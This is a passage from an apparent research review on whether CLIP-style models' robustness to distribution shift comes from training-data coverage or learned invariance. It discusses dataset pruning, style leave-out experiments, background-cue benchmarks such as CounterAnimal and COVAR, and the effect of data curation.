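The narrowest version of the coverage explanation is that CLIP recognises a test sketch because it trained on almost the same sketch. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues tested this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) by removing every LAION picture that was more similar to the test images than ImageNet's own training pictures are. Doing this for six ImageNet test sets at once left about 187 million of 200 million pictures.

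CLIP models trained on the pruned data lost accuracy on some tests but were still far more robust than ImageNet models of similar accuracy. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues concluded that similarity to the test images alone could not explain CLIP's performance, and that other properties of the data must lead CLIP to learn more general features.

They also did the opposite and removed pictures unlike the test images. This left 100 million pictures, a quarter of the original LAION-400M, and CLIP models trained on this subset were as robust as those trained on the full dataset. That result fits the coverage explanation better. If variety itself were responsible, removing so many pictures unlike the tests should have reduced robustness.

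Pruning in the first experiment removed sketches that closely resembled particular test sketches, but not sketches in general. In a 2024 follow-up, the same research group (Mayilvahanan and colleagues) found that drawings, paintings and similar pictures still made up at least 6.4% of the pruned dataset, or at least 11 million images, compared with at least 7.9% before pruning. The models had therefore still trained on the style of the test images, a problem called domain contamination.

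### Removing every drawing and painting

To remove the style as a whole, Mayilvahanan and colleagues sorted 200 million pictures into natural images, renditions and ambiguous cases, mainly by texture. Photographs and detailed computer renderings with fine texture count as natural, while sketches, paintings and graphics with flat or simplified texture count as renditions. A tattoo on a clearly visible hand, for example, is ambiguous.

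One annotator labelled 19,000 random LAION pictures and 1,000 from each of twelve test sets. Two others relabelled 3,000 of the LAION pictures, and the majority label matched the original for 93% of them. The team then trained classifiers on 13,000 of the labelled LAION pictures and chose one to find natural images and another to find renditions. They set each classifier's confidence threshold so that 98% of the validation pictures it accepted belonged to the right category (98% precision).

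This precision meant leaving nearly two thirds of the pictures out of both sets. About 57 million went into LAION-Natural and 16 million into LAION-Rendition. A few renditions probably remain in LAION-Natural, which would make models trained on it look slightly better on renditions than they should.

The test sets needed cleaning too. ImageNet-R is supposed to contain only renditions, but of 1,000 pictures labelled from it, 22 were natural and 119 were ambiguous. Filtering with the classifiers reduced ImageNet-R from 30,000 pictures to 15,847, and ImageNet-Sketch from 50,889 to 34,564. The team also cleaned DomainNet, which has pictures of 345 classes in six styles: photographs ("real"), clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and very simple doodles ("quickdraw").

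The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned tests for CLIP models trained from scratch on four datasets of about 57 million images each. Five of the tests contain photographs and seven contain renditions.

| Training data | Renditions in the training data | Photographic tests (%) | Rendition tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | almost none | 39.72 | 17.81 |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million pictures replaced by renditions | 13 million | 38.97 | 40.78 |
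| LAION-Natural with 16 million replaced | 16 million | 38.58 | 42.07 |
| Random LAION sample | roughly 4.5 to 8 million | 36.99 | 39.58 |

Replacing 13 million photographs with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on photographs by less than one percentage point. LAION-Natural scored 21.98% on the original, uncleaned rendition tests, so stray photographs in those tests had made the drop in rendition accuracy look smaller than it was.

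The comparison between LAION-Natural and the random sample isn't perfectly controlled, because the random sample also has many ambiguous pictures that LAION-Natural lacks. The models with replaced pictures avoid this problem. But Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not match the subjects of the two sets, so the renditions may also have supplied more examples of some classes.

The comparison between LAION-Natural and random samples was repeated with 4 to 57 million pictures. Both models improved with more training data, but on most rendition tests the model trained on LAION-Natural's photographs had about 40% of the random-sample model's accuracy at every size. On photographic tests, the two models were about equal or the LAION-Natural model was slightly ahead.

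Mayilvahanan and colleagues say that web-scale training creates an "illusion" of generalisation to new domains. This is close to right as a criticism of the idea that varied photographs are enough. LAION-Natural came from a very large number of websites, cameras and photographers, yet training on it instead of ordinary LAION brought effective robustness on renditions down much closer to that of ImageNet models. Still, 17.81% accuracy is far above chance on tests with 200 or more classes, so photographs teach a network something about drawings.

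In another experiment that supports this, they added increasing numbers of renditions to photograph collections of different sizes. Models that started with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions. Photographs and renditions therefore appear to share some features, and a small number of renditions helps the network apply those features to the new style. The best proportion is less clear, because the paper's text recommends between one and three photographs per rendition, while a figure caption gives the reverse ratio.

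On photographic shifts (ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet), by contrast, LAION-Natural models had about the same effective robustness as models trained on unfiltered LAION. So CLIP's advantage on unusual viewpoints and backgrounds does not depend on drawings. It could come from invariance, because many photographers supply varied views of each object, or from coverage, because the data includes unusual photographs, such as chairs lying on their sides. Distinguishing these explanations would require removing the unusual photographs, which the style filter left in.

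The drop on renditions doesn't rule out invariance either, because LAION-Natural has almost no variation in style to learn from. A better test is to train on several styles and leave one out.

### Adding other styles

Kempf and colleagues ran this test with DomainNet. They trained CLIP models on photographs from ImageNet-Captions and DomainNet, adding different sets of DomainNet's other styles. They kept the size of the training data roughly constant, so a mixture with more styles had fewer pictures in each.

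The test used 15 classes, including penguin, banana, saxophone and traffic light. Since the models chose among all 345 DomainNet classes, chance was about 0.3%. When sketches were the test style, the main comparison was between three models:

1. One trained almost entirely on photographs, including photographs of the 15 classes.
2. One that also trained on clip art, infographics, paintings and doodles of every class, but no sketches.
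3. One that trained on all five non-photographic styles, including sketches of the 15 classes.

They repeated this with each of the other styles as the test. The last column, calculated from their averages over three training runs, shows what fraction of the gap between the photograph-only model and the fully trained one the other styles closed.

| Test style | Photographs only (%) | Other styles added (%) | Test style and classes included (%) | Share of gap closed |
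|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketch | 19.5 | 30.1 | 44.3 | 43% |
| Clip art | 20.3 | 27.4 | 36.6 | 44% |
| Infographic | 11.8 | 13.6 | 18.8 | 26% |
| Painting | 34.1 | 33.8 | 41.8 | none |
| Quickdraw | 0.8 | 4.8 | 51.5 | 8% |

The gain on sketches is this section's best evidence for the invariance explanation. Adding other styles raised the model's accuracy on DomainNet's sketches by more than half, even though it had never trained on those sketches. Most of the gap remained, however, and the 43% figure depends on the choice of upper limit. A model trained on only photographs and sketches reached 50.3%, presumably because the fixed dataset size left room for more sketches. Measured against that model, the other styles closed only 34% of the gap.

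The gains came from styles that look like the test style, as the coverage explanation predicts. When sketches were the test, clip art and paintings helped most, while infographics and quickdraw helped little or slightly reduced accuracy. Sketches helped most when clip art was the test. Under a simple version of the invariance explanation, a very different style such as quickdraw would have been especially useful, because it shows most clearly that colour, texture and detail are dispensable. Adding other styles did not improve accuracy on paintings, perhaps because many paintings already resemble photographs in their detail.

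Kempf and colleagues also measured how many test-style pictures of the tested classes a model needed to close the rest of the gap. They added between 5% and 80% of the available pictures while keeping the total size of the training set constant. For most styles, accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the number of pictures added, and reached the upper limit only when all of the available pictures were included. A network that already had style-independent features should have needed only a few examples, so this result also looks more like an effect of coverage.

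The effect did not require captions. When other styles were added, ordinary classifiers trained on the same mixtures improved from 15.0% to 27.4% on sketches and from 17.6% to 30.8% on clip art. Kempf and colleagues report that CLIP was more robust overall, but the classifiers had higher average accuracy on four of the five left-out styles. CLIP's advantage was clearer when the training data included part of the test style.

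### Seeing some sketches but not others

A left-out style is a hard test because it is entirely new to the model, but Kempf and colleagues found that training on other classes in that style did not always help. When they added sketches of the 330 untested classes to training data containing all the other styles, accuracy on sketches of the 15 tested classes was 28.1%, compared with 30.1% without any sketches. Without the other styles, accuracy was 19.2% with the added sketches and 19.5% without them. These differences are within the variation between training runs, but similar exposure to clip art lowered accuracy on it from 20.3% to 17.1% when photographs were the only other data.

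They attribute this to a shortcut the model learned. Every training sketch belonged to one of the 330 classes, so the model came to treat sketch style as a sign that the answer was one of them. At test time, those classes were among the possible answers, and the model chose them too often. To check this, they replaced the training sketches with ImageNet-Sketch images whose subjects were not among the 345 possible answers. Accuracy rose from 28.1% to 36.9% when the training data included the other styles, and from 19.2% to 27.1% when it did not.

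This is a small, controlled example of a spurious feature in pooled data. The other styles contained pictures of all 345 classes, so style had little to do with class in the data as a whole. Despite this diversity elsewhere in the dataset, the model still learned the link between sketches and the 330 classes, because the sketches included no counterexamples.

The model that scored 36.9% had trained on photographs, clip art and paintings of penguins, and on sketches of other subjects, but not on DomainNet's sketches of penguins. It still closed about 70% of the gap between the photograph-only model and the fully trained one. The strictest version of the coverage explanation, in which accuracy depends only on how often each combination of class and style occurred, cannot account for this. The network combined what it had learned about penguins with what it had learned about sketches.

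Kempf and colleagues suggest that the same ability explains the earlier pruning experiment. After Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues removed the close matches to the test images, LAION still contained millions of renditions of other subjects, and CLIP may have combined these with photographs of the tested classes. This is plausible, but the remaining data may also have included sketches of the tested classes that were less similar to the test images, which would make the task easier.

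Vuong and colleagues' theorem requires the training data to contain all combinations of causal and spurious features, but these networks did fairly well with some missing, so full coverage is not always necessary. Their ability to handle missing combinations was uneven, though, and did not extend to every style.

### Quickdraw and shared internal features

Quickdraw was the clearest failure. A model trained on doodles of the 330 other classes, along with every other style, recognised doodles of those classes with 50.7% accuracy, but doodles of the 15 tested classes with only 1.7%. It had learned to recognise doodles, and had learned the tested classes from other styles, but it could not combine the two to recognise doodles of the tested classes.

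Kempf and colleagues generated the captions from templates. Half of the templates named the style ("a doodle of a lion"), which might have encouraged the network to represent doodles separately, and the other half used a neutral word such as "image". When they used only neutral captions, the final representations of doodles moved closer to those of other pictures, but accuracy on the tested classes fell to 0.7%.

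For each class and style, they then identified a circuit in the image network, consisting of the neurons with the largest effect on the prediction and the strongest connections between them. On a scale from 0 to 1, quickdraw circuits had an average similarity of 0.218 to those for other styles, compared with an average of 0.268 for the remaining styles. Quickdraw also shared fewer important neurons with the other styles, especially for the tested classes. The network seems to have processed doodles through partly separate circuits, which worked for the classes it had seen in that style but didn't help with the others.

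In a second analysis, Kempf and colleagues examined the styles on which generalisation worked better. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal representation into features of which only a few are active at once, and counted how many of a class's most important features were shared between styles. Adding other styles increased this overlap by 7.1 percentage points for clip art and 4.1 points for sketches, even though the added data did not include the test style.

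We would expect shared features if the invariance explanation were right, so this is direct but limited evidence that varied styles can have some of the proposed effect. The increases are modest, and they come from models trained on CC-12M, which already contains many sketches and pieces of clip art, because the method extracted poor features from the cleaner ImageNet-Captions models. The circuit comparison relies heavily on one unusual style. Sharing is also only correlated with accuracy, and showing that it caused the generalisation would require changing the shared features and measuring the effect.

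### Whether the results extend to larger models

Most of these models were trained on small datasets by the standards of web pretraining. Nguyen and colleagues used no more than 15 million image-text pairs in most experiments, Mayilvahanan and colleagues used up to 57 million, and Kempf and colleagues used base datasets of about half a million to 10 million. The original CLIP was trained on 400 million pairs, and later open versions on 2 billion.

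The main argument for extending the results to larger scales is that more data usually moves models along a line without changing the line. The stable gap between LAION-Natural and ordinary LAION over a fourteenfold range of sizes is consistent with this. There is less evidence about the ability to combine styles and subjects. When Kempf and colleagues used CC-12M as the base, adding other styles raised accuracy on left-out sketches only from 48.3% to 51.2%. That smaller gain doesn't establish a limit on larger models, because CC-12M already contained sketches and the added pictures made up a smaller share of the data. A clean test at the scale of current pretraining would need billions of pictures sorted by style, with one style reliably removed.

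### Robots and environments that can be counted

Nobody can say how many environments a web corpus contains, but robotics researchers can directly vary the number of rooms or scenes they use.

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) describes such an experiment with real robots, which learned to pour water and to arrange a computer mouse by imitating human demonstrations. To compare environments, the researchers kept the object the same and collected 120 demonstrations in each of 32 places. The robots performed better in new places as the number of training environments grew. The paper describes this trend with a power law, in which each doubling of the number of environments changes the measured quantity by the same factor.

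This kind of imitation learning resembles pooled training, so the result supports the practical side of the claim about web data, that more environments can help without a special invariance objective. But it can't distinguish between the two explanations, because a new room is more likely to look like one of the training rooms when there are 32 of them than when there are four. The demonstrations also showed the robot the right action in every room, whereas the web rarely covers one task so consistently.

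*Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization* (Yang, Finn and Sadigh, 2025) tested much larger numbers of environments in simulation. It trained robots to cope with new camera positions, lighting and clutter, using demonstrations and still images of scenes in which these conditions changed while everything relevant to the task stayed fixed. With ten images per state, raising the number of environments from 100 to 10,000 increased the success rate under new camera positions from 0.27 to 0.43. With 10,000 environments, going from 5 to 20 images per state increased it from 0.38 to 0.48. This success rate grew roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data, with each tenfold increase in environments adding an average of about eight percentage points.

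This was not pooled training, however. Yang and colleagues told the network which images showed the same state. For a pair of images with internal representations *u* and *v*, the added loss was

‖*u* − *v*‖² if they showed the same state, and
max(0, 0.5 − ‖*u* − *v*‖²) if they did not.

The first line penalises any difference caused by the camera, lighting or clutter. The second keeps the representations of different states apart, since otherwise the network could satisfy the first by representing every image identically. Such pairs contain more information than environment labels because they identify exactly which changes the network should ignore. Further losses trained the network to predict camera positions and object locations.

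The most relevant comparison used DROID, a large open dataset of robot demonstrations. Adding DROID to the training data in the ordinary way gave success rates of about 0.20 and 0.30 on two tasks under new camera positions, little better than leaving it out. Using it with the invariance method gave 0.60 and 0.70. These figures are rough because each method had only 20 real-world trials, but the difference is large. DROID has only two camera views of each state, which may be too few for ordinary training to benefit. Those views still contained useful information about what to ignore, and the network learned much more from it when the training objective explicitly included invariance.

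## Tests of web-trained models on spurious cues

Standard distribution-shift test sets rarely reverse the correlation between a cue and a label, so a model can do well on them while still relying on a spurious cue, such as the grass in photos of cows. A more direct test of the claim about web data breaks this correlation and measures how far accuracy falls. The results depend heavily on whether the correlation is common on the web or exists only in a benchmark's training set.

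### CounterAnimal

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built a test called CounterAnimal from photographs on iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife observations. For each animal class they used from ImageNet, they collected the latest 300 to 800 photographs. They discarded pictures with wrong labels, damaged pixels or several kinds of animal, and those in which the animal was largely hidden or filled less than half the frame. They then labelled each remaining photograph by hand with one of 14 backgrounds, such as snow, grass, water or sky.

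In the last step, Wang and colleagues had a CLIP model trained on 400 million LAION image-text pairs classify every photograph, choosing from all 1,000 ImageNet class names. They kept the 45 classes for which accuracy differed by more than 5 percentage points between backgrounds. For each class, they put photographs with the highest-accuracy background in an "easy" group and those with the lowest-accuracy background in a "hard" group, which gave 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. The CLIP model correctly classified 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass, and 87.8% of vultures in the sky but 41.8% in trees.

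They then tested other models on the same photographs. Most of the image networks in the table are vision transformers (ViT), which divide a picture into square patches. In each model's name, the letter gives the network's size, from B (base) through L and H to bigG, and the number gives the patch width in pixels.

| Model | Training data | Easy (%) | Hard (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
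| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | LAION, 400 million pairs | 73.1 | 52.2 | 20.9 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | LAION, 2 billion | 73.2 | 53.2 | 20.0 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | DataComp, 1 billion, filtered | 80.4 | 64.2 | 16.1 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | LAION, 400 million | 80.9 | 63.3 | 17.6 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | LAION, 2 billion | 82.2 | 66.3 | 16.0 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | DataComp, 1 billion, filtered | 89.3 | 79.9 | 9.4 |
| CLIP, ViT-bigG/14 | LAION, 2 billion | 87.6 | 77.0 | 10.6 |
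| Classifier, ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.4 | 66.1 | 15.4 |
| Classifier, ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0 | 75.0 | 10.0 |
| Classifier, ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1 | 81.5 | 7.7 |

Larger networks had smaller drops. Training on five times as much LAION data reduced the drop by only one or two points, and OpenAI's 400 million pairs gave smaller drops (16.5 points for ViT-B/16 and 15.1 for ViT-L/14) than LAION's 2 billion. Wang and colleagues conclude that collecting more data does not remove much of the bias. This agrees with the arithmetic on pooled data, because adding pictures from the same mix leaves the share of counterexamples unchanged.

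The ImageNet classifiers had smaller drops than most of the CLIP models, the reverse of the usual result on shifted versions of ImageNet. But they had trained on labelled examples of exactly these classes, so they were more accurate on the easy photographs, and drops tend to shrink as accuracy approaches 100%. The difference in drops is smaller between models with similar accuracy on the easy photographs. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 fell from 85.4% on these to 70.3% on the hard ones, while the ImageNet ViT-B/16 fell from 85.0% to 75.0%. The CLIP model with the highest accuracy on the hard photographs, which had trained on about 5 billion filtered pairs, lost 6.6 points, less than any of the ImageNet classifiers.

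### Whether the test is tilted against CLIP

A more serious problem with this comparison is that Wang and colleagues used a CLIP model's errors to choose the backgrounds. ImageNet-A has the opposite bias. Wang and colleagues argue that they had to choose backgrounds this way to find the cues that CLIP relies on. They also measured the effect of this choice by repeating the procedure with an ImageNet ResNet-50 in place of the CLIP model. The table gives the drops for ViT-B/16 networks, rounded to whole points.

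| Training | Backgrounds chosen with CLIP | Backgrounds chosen with an ImageNet classifier |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet labels | 10 | 18 |
| CLIP on LAION, 2 billion | 20 | 17 |
| CLIP on OpenAI's data | 17 | 17 |
| CLIP on DataComp | 16 | 16 |

Each kind of model looks worse on a test selected using a model of its own kind, and the ranking largely reverses when the selecting model changes. CounterAnimal therefore doesn't show that ImageNet classifiers rely less on backgrounds in general. Wang and colleagues interpret the reversal as evidence that different training data contain different spurious features.

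The drops for CLIP are more robust than the ranking. Two of the three CLIP models lost about as much when an ImageNet classifier chose the backgrounds as when a CLIP model did, so selection by CLIP does not fully explain their losses. The original result does partly reflect Wang and colleagues' setup. When they replaced their single prompt with OpenAI's 80 templates, the drop for the CLIP model that had chosen the backgrounds fell from 30.2 points to 23.5.

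The easy and hard groups also contain separate photographs, which may differ in more than background. A vulture in the sky has its wings spread, while one in a tree usually has them folded. For Arctic foxes and ptarmigans, the easy background is snow and the hard one is grass, but the animals themselves are also white in winter and mostly brown in summer. A model that ignored the background could still misname the brown animals more often.

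Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, tried to measure how much of the drop comes from the background. Their method groups a picture's patches into clusters with similar internal representations, hides one cluster at a time from the model, and records how far the similarity to the predicted class falls. An error counts as background-driven if the regions that mattered most lie outside the object. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, but only 6.2% and 7.3% of those errors were background-driven. In about 60% of the errors, the model confused similar-looking animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

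On these figures, backgrounds cause errors on about 2.0% of the easy photographs and 3.4% of the hard ones, which explains only about one and a half points of a gap of more than 14. This is a strong objection to attributing the whole drop to reliance on backgrounds, but the method probably undercounts the errors that backgrounds cause. If a model relies mainly on the animal and uses the background only to decide between two similar species, the method counts the error as a confusion between animals.

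Agarwal and colleagues also built a test, COVAR, that keeps the object the same. They took 50 pictures from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 backgrounds, including beaches, railway tracks and kitchens. The same CLIP model's accuracy fell by an average of 23.8 points, with almost no change for some classes and drops of more than 50 points for a few. The share of errors that were background-driven rose to 15.6%. Because the object stays the same, the drop cannot come from differences between the animals in two sets of photographs, though editing artefacts may account for some of it.

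When Agarwal and colleagues also changed the object's size in the frame, the share of errors due to the background roughly doubled for most models. This fits the earlier argument that models trained on pooled data still use the background as a cue when objects are small or half-hidden. CounterAnimal excludes photographs of small animals, so it may understate how much models rely on the background in everyday pictures.

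COVAR also suggests a different explanation for the benefit of larger networks, which may do better on CounterAnimal mainly because they are better at telling similar animals apart. Among CLIP models trained on 2 billion LAION pairs, the drop on CounterAnimal was 16.0 points for ViT-L/14 and 10.6 for the larger ViT-bigG/14. But both models made background-driven errors on 6.8% of COVAR's pictures with new backgrounds (each model's error rate multiplied by the background-driven share of its errors).

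### Why contrastive training can keep the background

Wang and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that CLIP's training objective does not remove spurious features. They use almost the same simplified world as Xue and colleagues' theorem, but let the background be stronger than the animal. Let *m* be the strength of the background relative to the animal's average of 1, and let σ² be the variation in the animal's appearance. If the background almost always agrees with the label in training and varies little, the trained model's accuracy on pictures with misleading backgrounds is at most about

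Φ( (σ² + 2 − 2*m*) / (σ(1 + σ²)) ).

With σ = 1, this accuracy is 69% for *m* = 1, the figure from Xue and colleagues' version. It falls to 50% for *m* = 1.5 and 31% for *m* = 2. The theorem applies when *m* is at least (σ² + 2)/2, where the model does no better than chance on these pictures. More data doesn't help, because the theorem describes what the model converges to as the dataset grows.

The two theorems are compatible because each describes a different strength of background. Wang and colleagues' theorem doesn't compare CLIP with an ordinary classifier, so their claim that the contrastive objective gives no additional robustness rests on experiments. One experiment used coloured digits and gave the contrastive method perfect information about both digit and colour. When shape predicted the label 75% of the time and colour 90%, contrastive training scored 16.4% on digits with mostly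 reversed colours, and supervised training scored 17.1%. Results with more classes were similar. This supports the view that the correlation in the data matters more than the choice of loss, at least when the captions contain only these two features.

### Worst-group accuracy without fine-tuning

Another common test groups the pictures by label and spurious feature, such as waterbirds on land, and reports *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. *Prompting is a Double-Edged Sword* (Setlur, Garg and colleagues, 2024) used this test to compare classifiers trained on each benchmark with zero-shot models, CLIP for pictures and the language model Llama-2 for text. According to the abstract, zero-shot performance was "no better" than ordinary training, but the detailed results are more mixed.

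| Benchmark | Correlated features | Zero-shot: average / worst group (%) | Ordinary training: average / worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | type of bird, water or land behind it | 92.0 / 59.4 | 98.8 / 70.7 |
| CelebA | hair colour, gender | 81.1 / 77.7 | 95.0 / 54.8 |
| CivilComments | toxicity of a comment, groups it mentions | 85.8 / 59.3 | 92.4 / 61.4 |
| MNLI | relation between two sentences, negation words | 84.8 / 76.5 | 87.7 / 67.3 |

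Zero-shot models did worse than the baselines on the worst group in Waterbirds and slightly worse in CivilComments, but much better in CelebA and MNLI. This fits Radford and colleagues' point that zero-shot models can exploit only the correlations that a benchmark shares with their pretraining data. Seabirds, for example, appear over water in most photographs. The baseline for images was a linear classifier on top of CLIP's features, so it also depended on web data.

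Setlur and colleagues then tested larger models, using three sizes of CLIP on Waterbirds and language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters on the text tasks. As model size increased, the gap between average and worst-group accuracy stayed the same or widened. Where the gap stayed the same, worst-group accuracy may still have risen along with average accuracy, but the larger models did not become less dependent on the cue relative to their overall accuracy.

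The same models identified the spurious feature very well. On Waterbirds, CLIP identified the background correctly in 96.3% of pictures and in 90.6% of the worst group. Prompting it to ignore the background raised its worst-group accuracy at classifying the birds only from 59.4% to 61.4%. Setlur and colleagues therefore proposed "Prompting for Robustness", which uses the model's answers about the background to sort labelled examples into groups. It then trains a classifier to minimise the error on the worst group. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 91.1%, close to the 93.2% from training with human group labels.

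That classifier was only a linear layer on CLIP's fixed features, so pretraining had already given those features enough information to recognise the birds on any background. The features also encoded the background, and matching pictures to class names mixed the information about bird and background. This is evidence against the strong form of the invariance explanation, in which diverse data makes a network discard spurious features. It is compatible with a weaker form, in which diverse data helps a network learn the invariant features alongside the spurious ones.

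### Newer tests

Zawish and Davy (2026), in *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP*, studied ways to make CLIP faster by discarding parts of the image. For comparison, they tested the full model, a ViT-L/14 trained on 2 billion LAION pairs, on eight benchmarks. Five of these define groups by a cue as well as by class, and the full model's worst-group accuracy on them was 50.8% (Waterbirds), 22.8% (UrbanCars), 79.6% (CelebA), 86.7% (MetaShifts) and 87.5% (ImageNet-9).

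The low score on UrbanCars is hard to interpret because average accuracy was only 51.2% on a two-class task, so the model could barely do the task. The high score on ImageNet-9 is evidence in CLIP's favour, because the model still recognised at least 87.5% of the objects in the group with backgrounds swapped in from other classes. However, the task has only nine broad classes, so there are fewer similar classes that a background could mislead the model into choosing.

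Zawish and Davy report that on Waterbirds the background patches matched the prompt "a photo of a bird" better than the bird did. They attribute this to backgrounds that regularly accompany a class in web captions, but did not measure how often that happens. The comparison is partly circular because, on datasets with misleading backgrounds, their method labels as the object whichever segment matches the prompt *least*, which largely guarantees the result. Their masking experiment is better evidence. Blacking out everything except the segment labeled as the object raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 50.8% to 66.5%, so something in the hidden regions had been misleading the model.

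Zero-shot models have an advantage when a correlation exists only in a benchmark's training set. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) includes a test with four dog breeds and six backgrounds, which are paired differently in training and testing. Zero-shot CLIP had the best overall results, followed by Qwen3-VL-Thinking, a newer model that takes images and text and reasons before answering. Corgis and deserts presumably aren't strongly linked on the web, so the zero-shot models wouldn't have learned to associate them. In another of the paper's tests, however, CLIP and the recent segmentation model SAM3 did worse than a model trained on the benchmark in the ordinary way.

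*Escaping the SpuriVerse* tests models on questions about everyday pictures rather than on classification. Its benchmark draws on questions that GPT-4o answered wrongly. GPT-4o and human reviewers selected errors that seemed to result from a spurious feature, such as an umbrella suggesting rain in a sunny scene. For each error, an image generator then made pictures with and without the feature. A question stayed in the benchmark if the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more. The final benchmark covers 124 kinds of misleading cue.

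In 2025 the best of 15 models answered 37.9% of the original 124 questions correctly, below the 40.7% expected from random guessing. The same models scored between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions from the same sources. The models include GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They are several generations old, so the scores describe the field in early 2025 rather than current systems.

The scores below chance also reflect how the questions were chosen. The original questions came from GPT-4o's own mistakes, so it scored only 15.3% on them, compared with 47.0% on newly generated pictures with the same cues. *Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs* (2025) reports that more than 60% of the correct answers are option B, so a model that always chose B would have beaten all 15 models tested. The largest category of cues (37%) covers cases in which a model attends to the most prominent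 object in the scene, a failure of attention that may have little to do with correlations in web data.

In the same paper, a prompt warning about spurious features raised GPT-4o's score from 16.1% to 41.9%. Training a small Qwen model on generated pictures of some cues raised its accuracy on unseen cues from 35.2% to 78.4%, but lowered its overall performance by about 14 points. This drop suggests that the cues help with ordinary questions, as we would expect if they are reliable in most of the training data. Part of the gain on unseen cues could come from the model learning that the answer is usually B, unless the options were reordered.

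### Correlations that most web sources share

Many of the failures on natural photographs involve cues that plausibly hold across most of the web, such as the snow around polar bears. For such a cue, data from many websites works like data from a single environment, because the cue varies little from site to site.

The most direct measurement of such correlations is a small count in the appendix to Wang and colleagues' paper. They used a search tool for LAION-5B, a collection of more than 5 billion image–text pairs, to find the 100 pictures that best matched each animal's name. They counted the backgrounds, leaving out cartoons, irrelevant pictures and unclear cases.

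| Animal | Easy background | Pictures | Hard background | Pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African hunting dog | grass | 78 | tree | 3 |
| Dung beetle | earth | 52 | human | 0 |
| Ostrich | ground | 30 | water | 0 |
| Polar bear | snow | 17 | grass | 1 |
| King snake | earth | 24 | grass | 21 |
| Arctic fox | snow | 23 | grass | 26 |
| Brambling (a finch) | grass | 9 | sky | 17 |

The easy background was the more common one for 36 of the 44 animals in the count, which supports the idea that CLIP does worse on combinations that are rare in its training data. The size of the accuracy drop follows the counts less closely. The CLIP model that Wang and colleagues used to choose the backgrounds lost 41 points on arctic foxes, for which grass was as common as snow, but only 21 on African hunting dogs, for which the hard background was very rare. The fox's summer coat may explain some of its larger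 drop. The backgrounds of other animals could matter too, since grass may make the model more likely to predict a red fox even if arctic foxes often appear on grass.

The count is a limited measurement of the web because the best matches for a name are probably more typical than a random sample, particularly if the search tool ranks pictures with a CLIP model, as many do. More importantly, the count merges all websites, so it doesn't show whether a correlation is shared across sources. That would require counting backgrounds separately for each website or type of website. A cue that holds in 90% of pictures on every site could give the same total as one that holds on nine sites out of ten and is reversed on the tenth, but only in the second case would there be a difference between sites that an invariance method could use.

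It is difficult to extend such counts beyond animals and backgrounds because nobody knows in advance which cues to look for. *SPELUNKA* (2026) notes that existing methods mostly search for groups of examples on which a model does badly at a defined classification task, and that methods are still lacking for datasets without such a task. Web pretraining data is an extreme case because its captions mention an almost unlimited range of subjects.

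Both explanations of robustness predict that models will fail on cues that most sources share. Testing which explanation is right would therefore require cues whose reliability differs greatly between websites, and counts of how often each combination occurs.

### Better-curated data

The best evidence that pretraining data can reduce reliance on spurious cues comes from filtered collections. On CounterAnimal, ViT-L/14 networks lost 16.0 points of accuracy when trained on 2 billion LAION pairs, but only 9.4 when trained on 1 billion pairs from DataComp and 10.2 when trained on 2 billion selected by Data Filtering Networks. Wang and colleagues consider improving data quality a promising way to reduce this reliance.

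But filtering also raised accuracy on the easy photographs, and models with similar easy accuracy had similar hard accuracy whether or not their data had been filtered this way. The DataComp ViT-B/16 scored 80.4% on the easy photographs and 64.2% on the hard ones, almost the same as the larger ViT-L/14 trained on 400 million LAION pairs (80.9% and 63.3%). Wang and colleagues report that the benefit persists when they measure effective robustness, but these comparisons suggest that filtering mostly moved models along the existing trend between easy and hard accuracy. Filtering still has practical value, because a small network trained on filtered data did about as well on the hard photographs as a much larger one trained on less carefully selected data.

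Agarwal and colleagues also conclude that curated data reduces reliance on backgrounds, but their results vary by model. On COVAR's pictures with new backgrounds, 15.7% of the DataComp ViT-L/14's errors were background-driven, compared with 17.1% for OpenAI's. For ViT-B/32, the DataComp model had the higher share, at 23.6% compared with 14.0%.

The broadest comparison is *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026), which covers 194 public models from 16 families and 24 training datasets. It reports that the size and curation of the training data predicted robustness to spurious correlations more reliably than other design choices did. This agrees with Wang and colleagues about curation but not about data size, which made little difference in their LAION comparison. Their DataComp results are closer to the newer finding, since a ViT-B/16 trained on a subset of 140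 million pairs lost 21.7 points, compared with 16.1 for the full collection, though the smaller run was also shorter.

None of these comparisons shows what the filters changed. The filters may have removed mismatched captions, which would help a network learn what each animal looks like, or raised the share of animals in unusual places. Counting backgrounds in a collection before and after filtering would help distinguish these possibilities.

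## Fine-tuning experiments: which failures pretraining repairs

Most people who use a pretrained model first train it further on data from their own task, which is called *fine-tuning*. These data, such as scans from one hospital, are usually much narrower than the web, so fine-tuning could undo any robustness that diverse pretraining produced. *Full fine-tuning* changes every weight, while *linear probing* trains only a new last layer.

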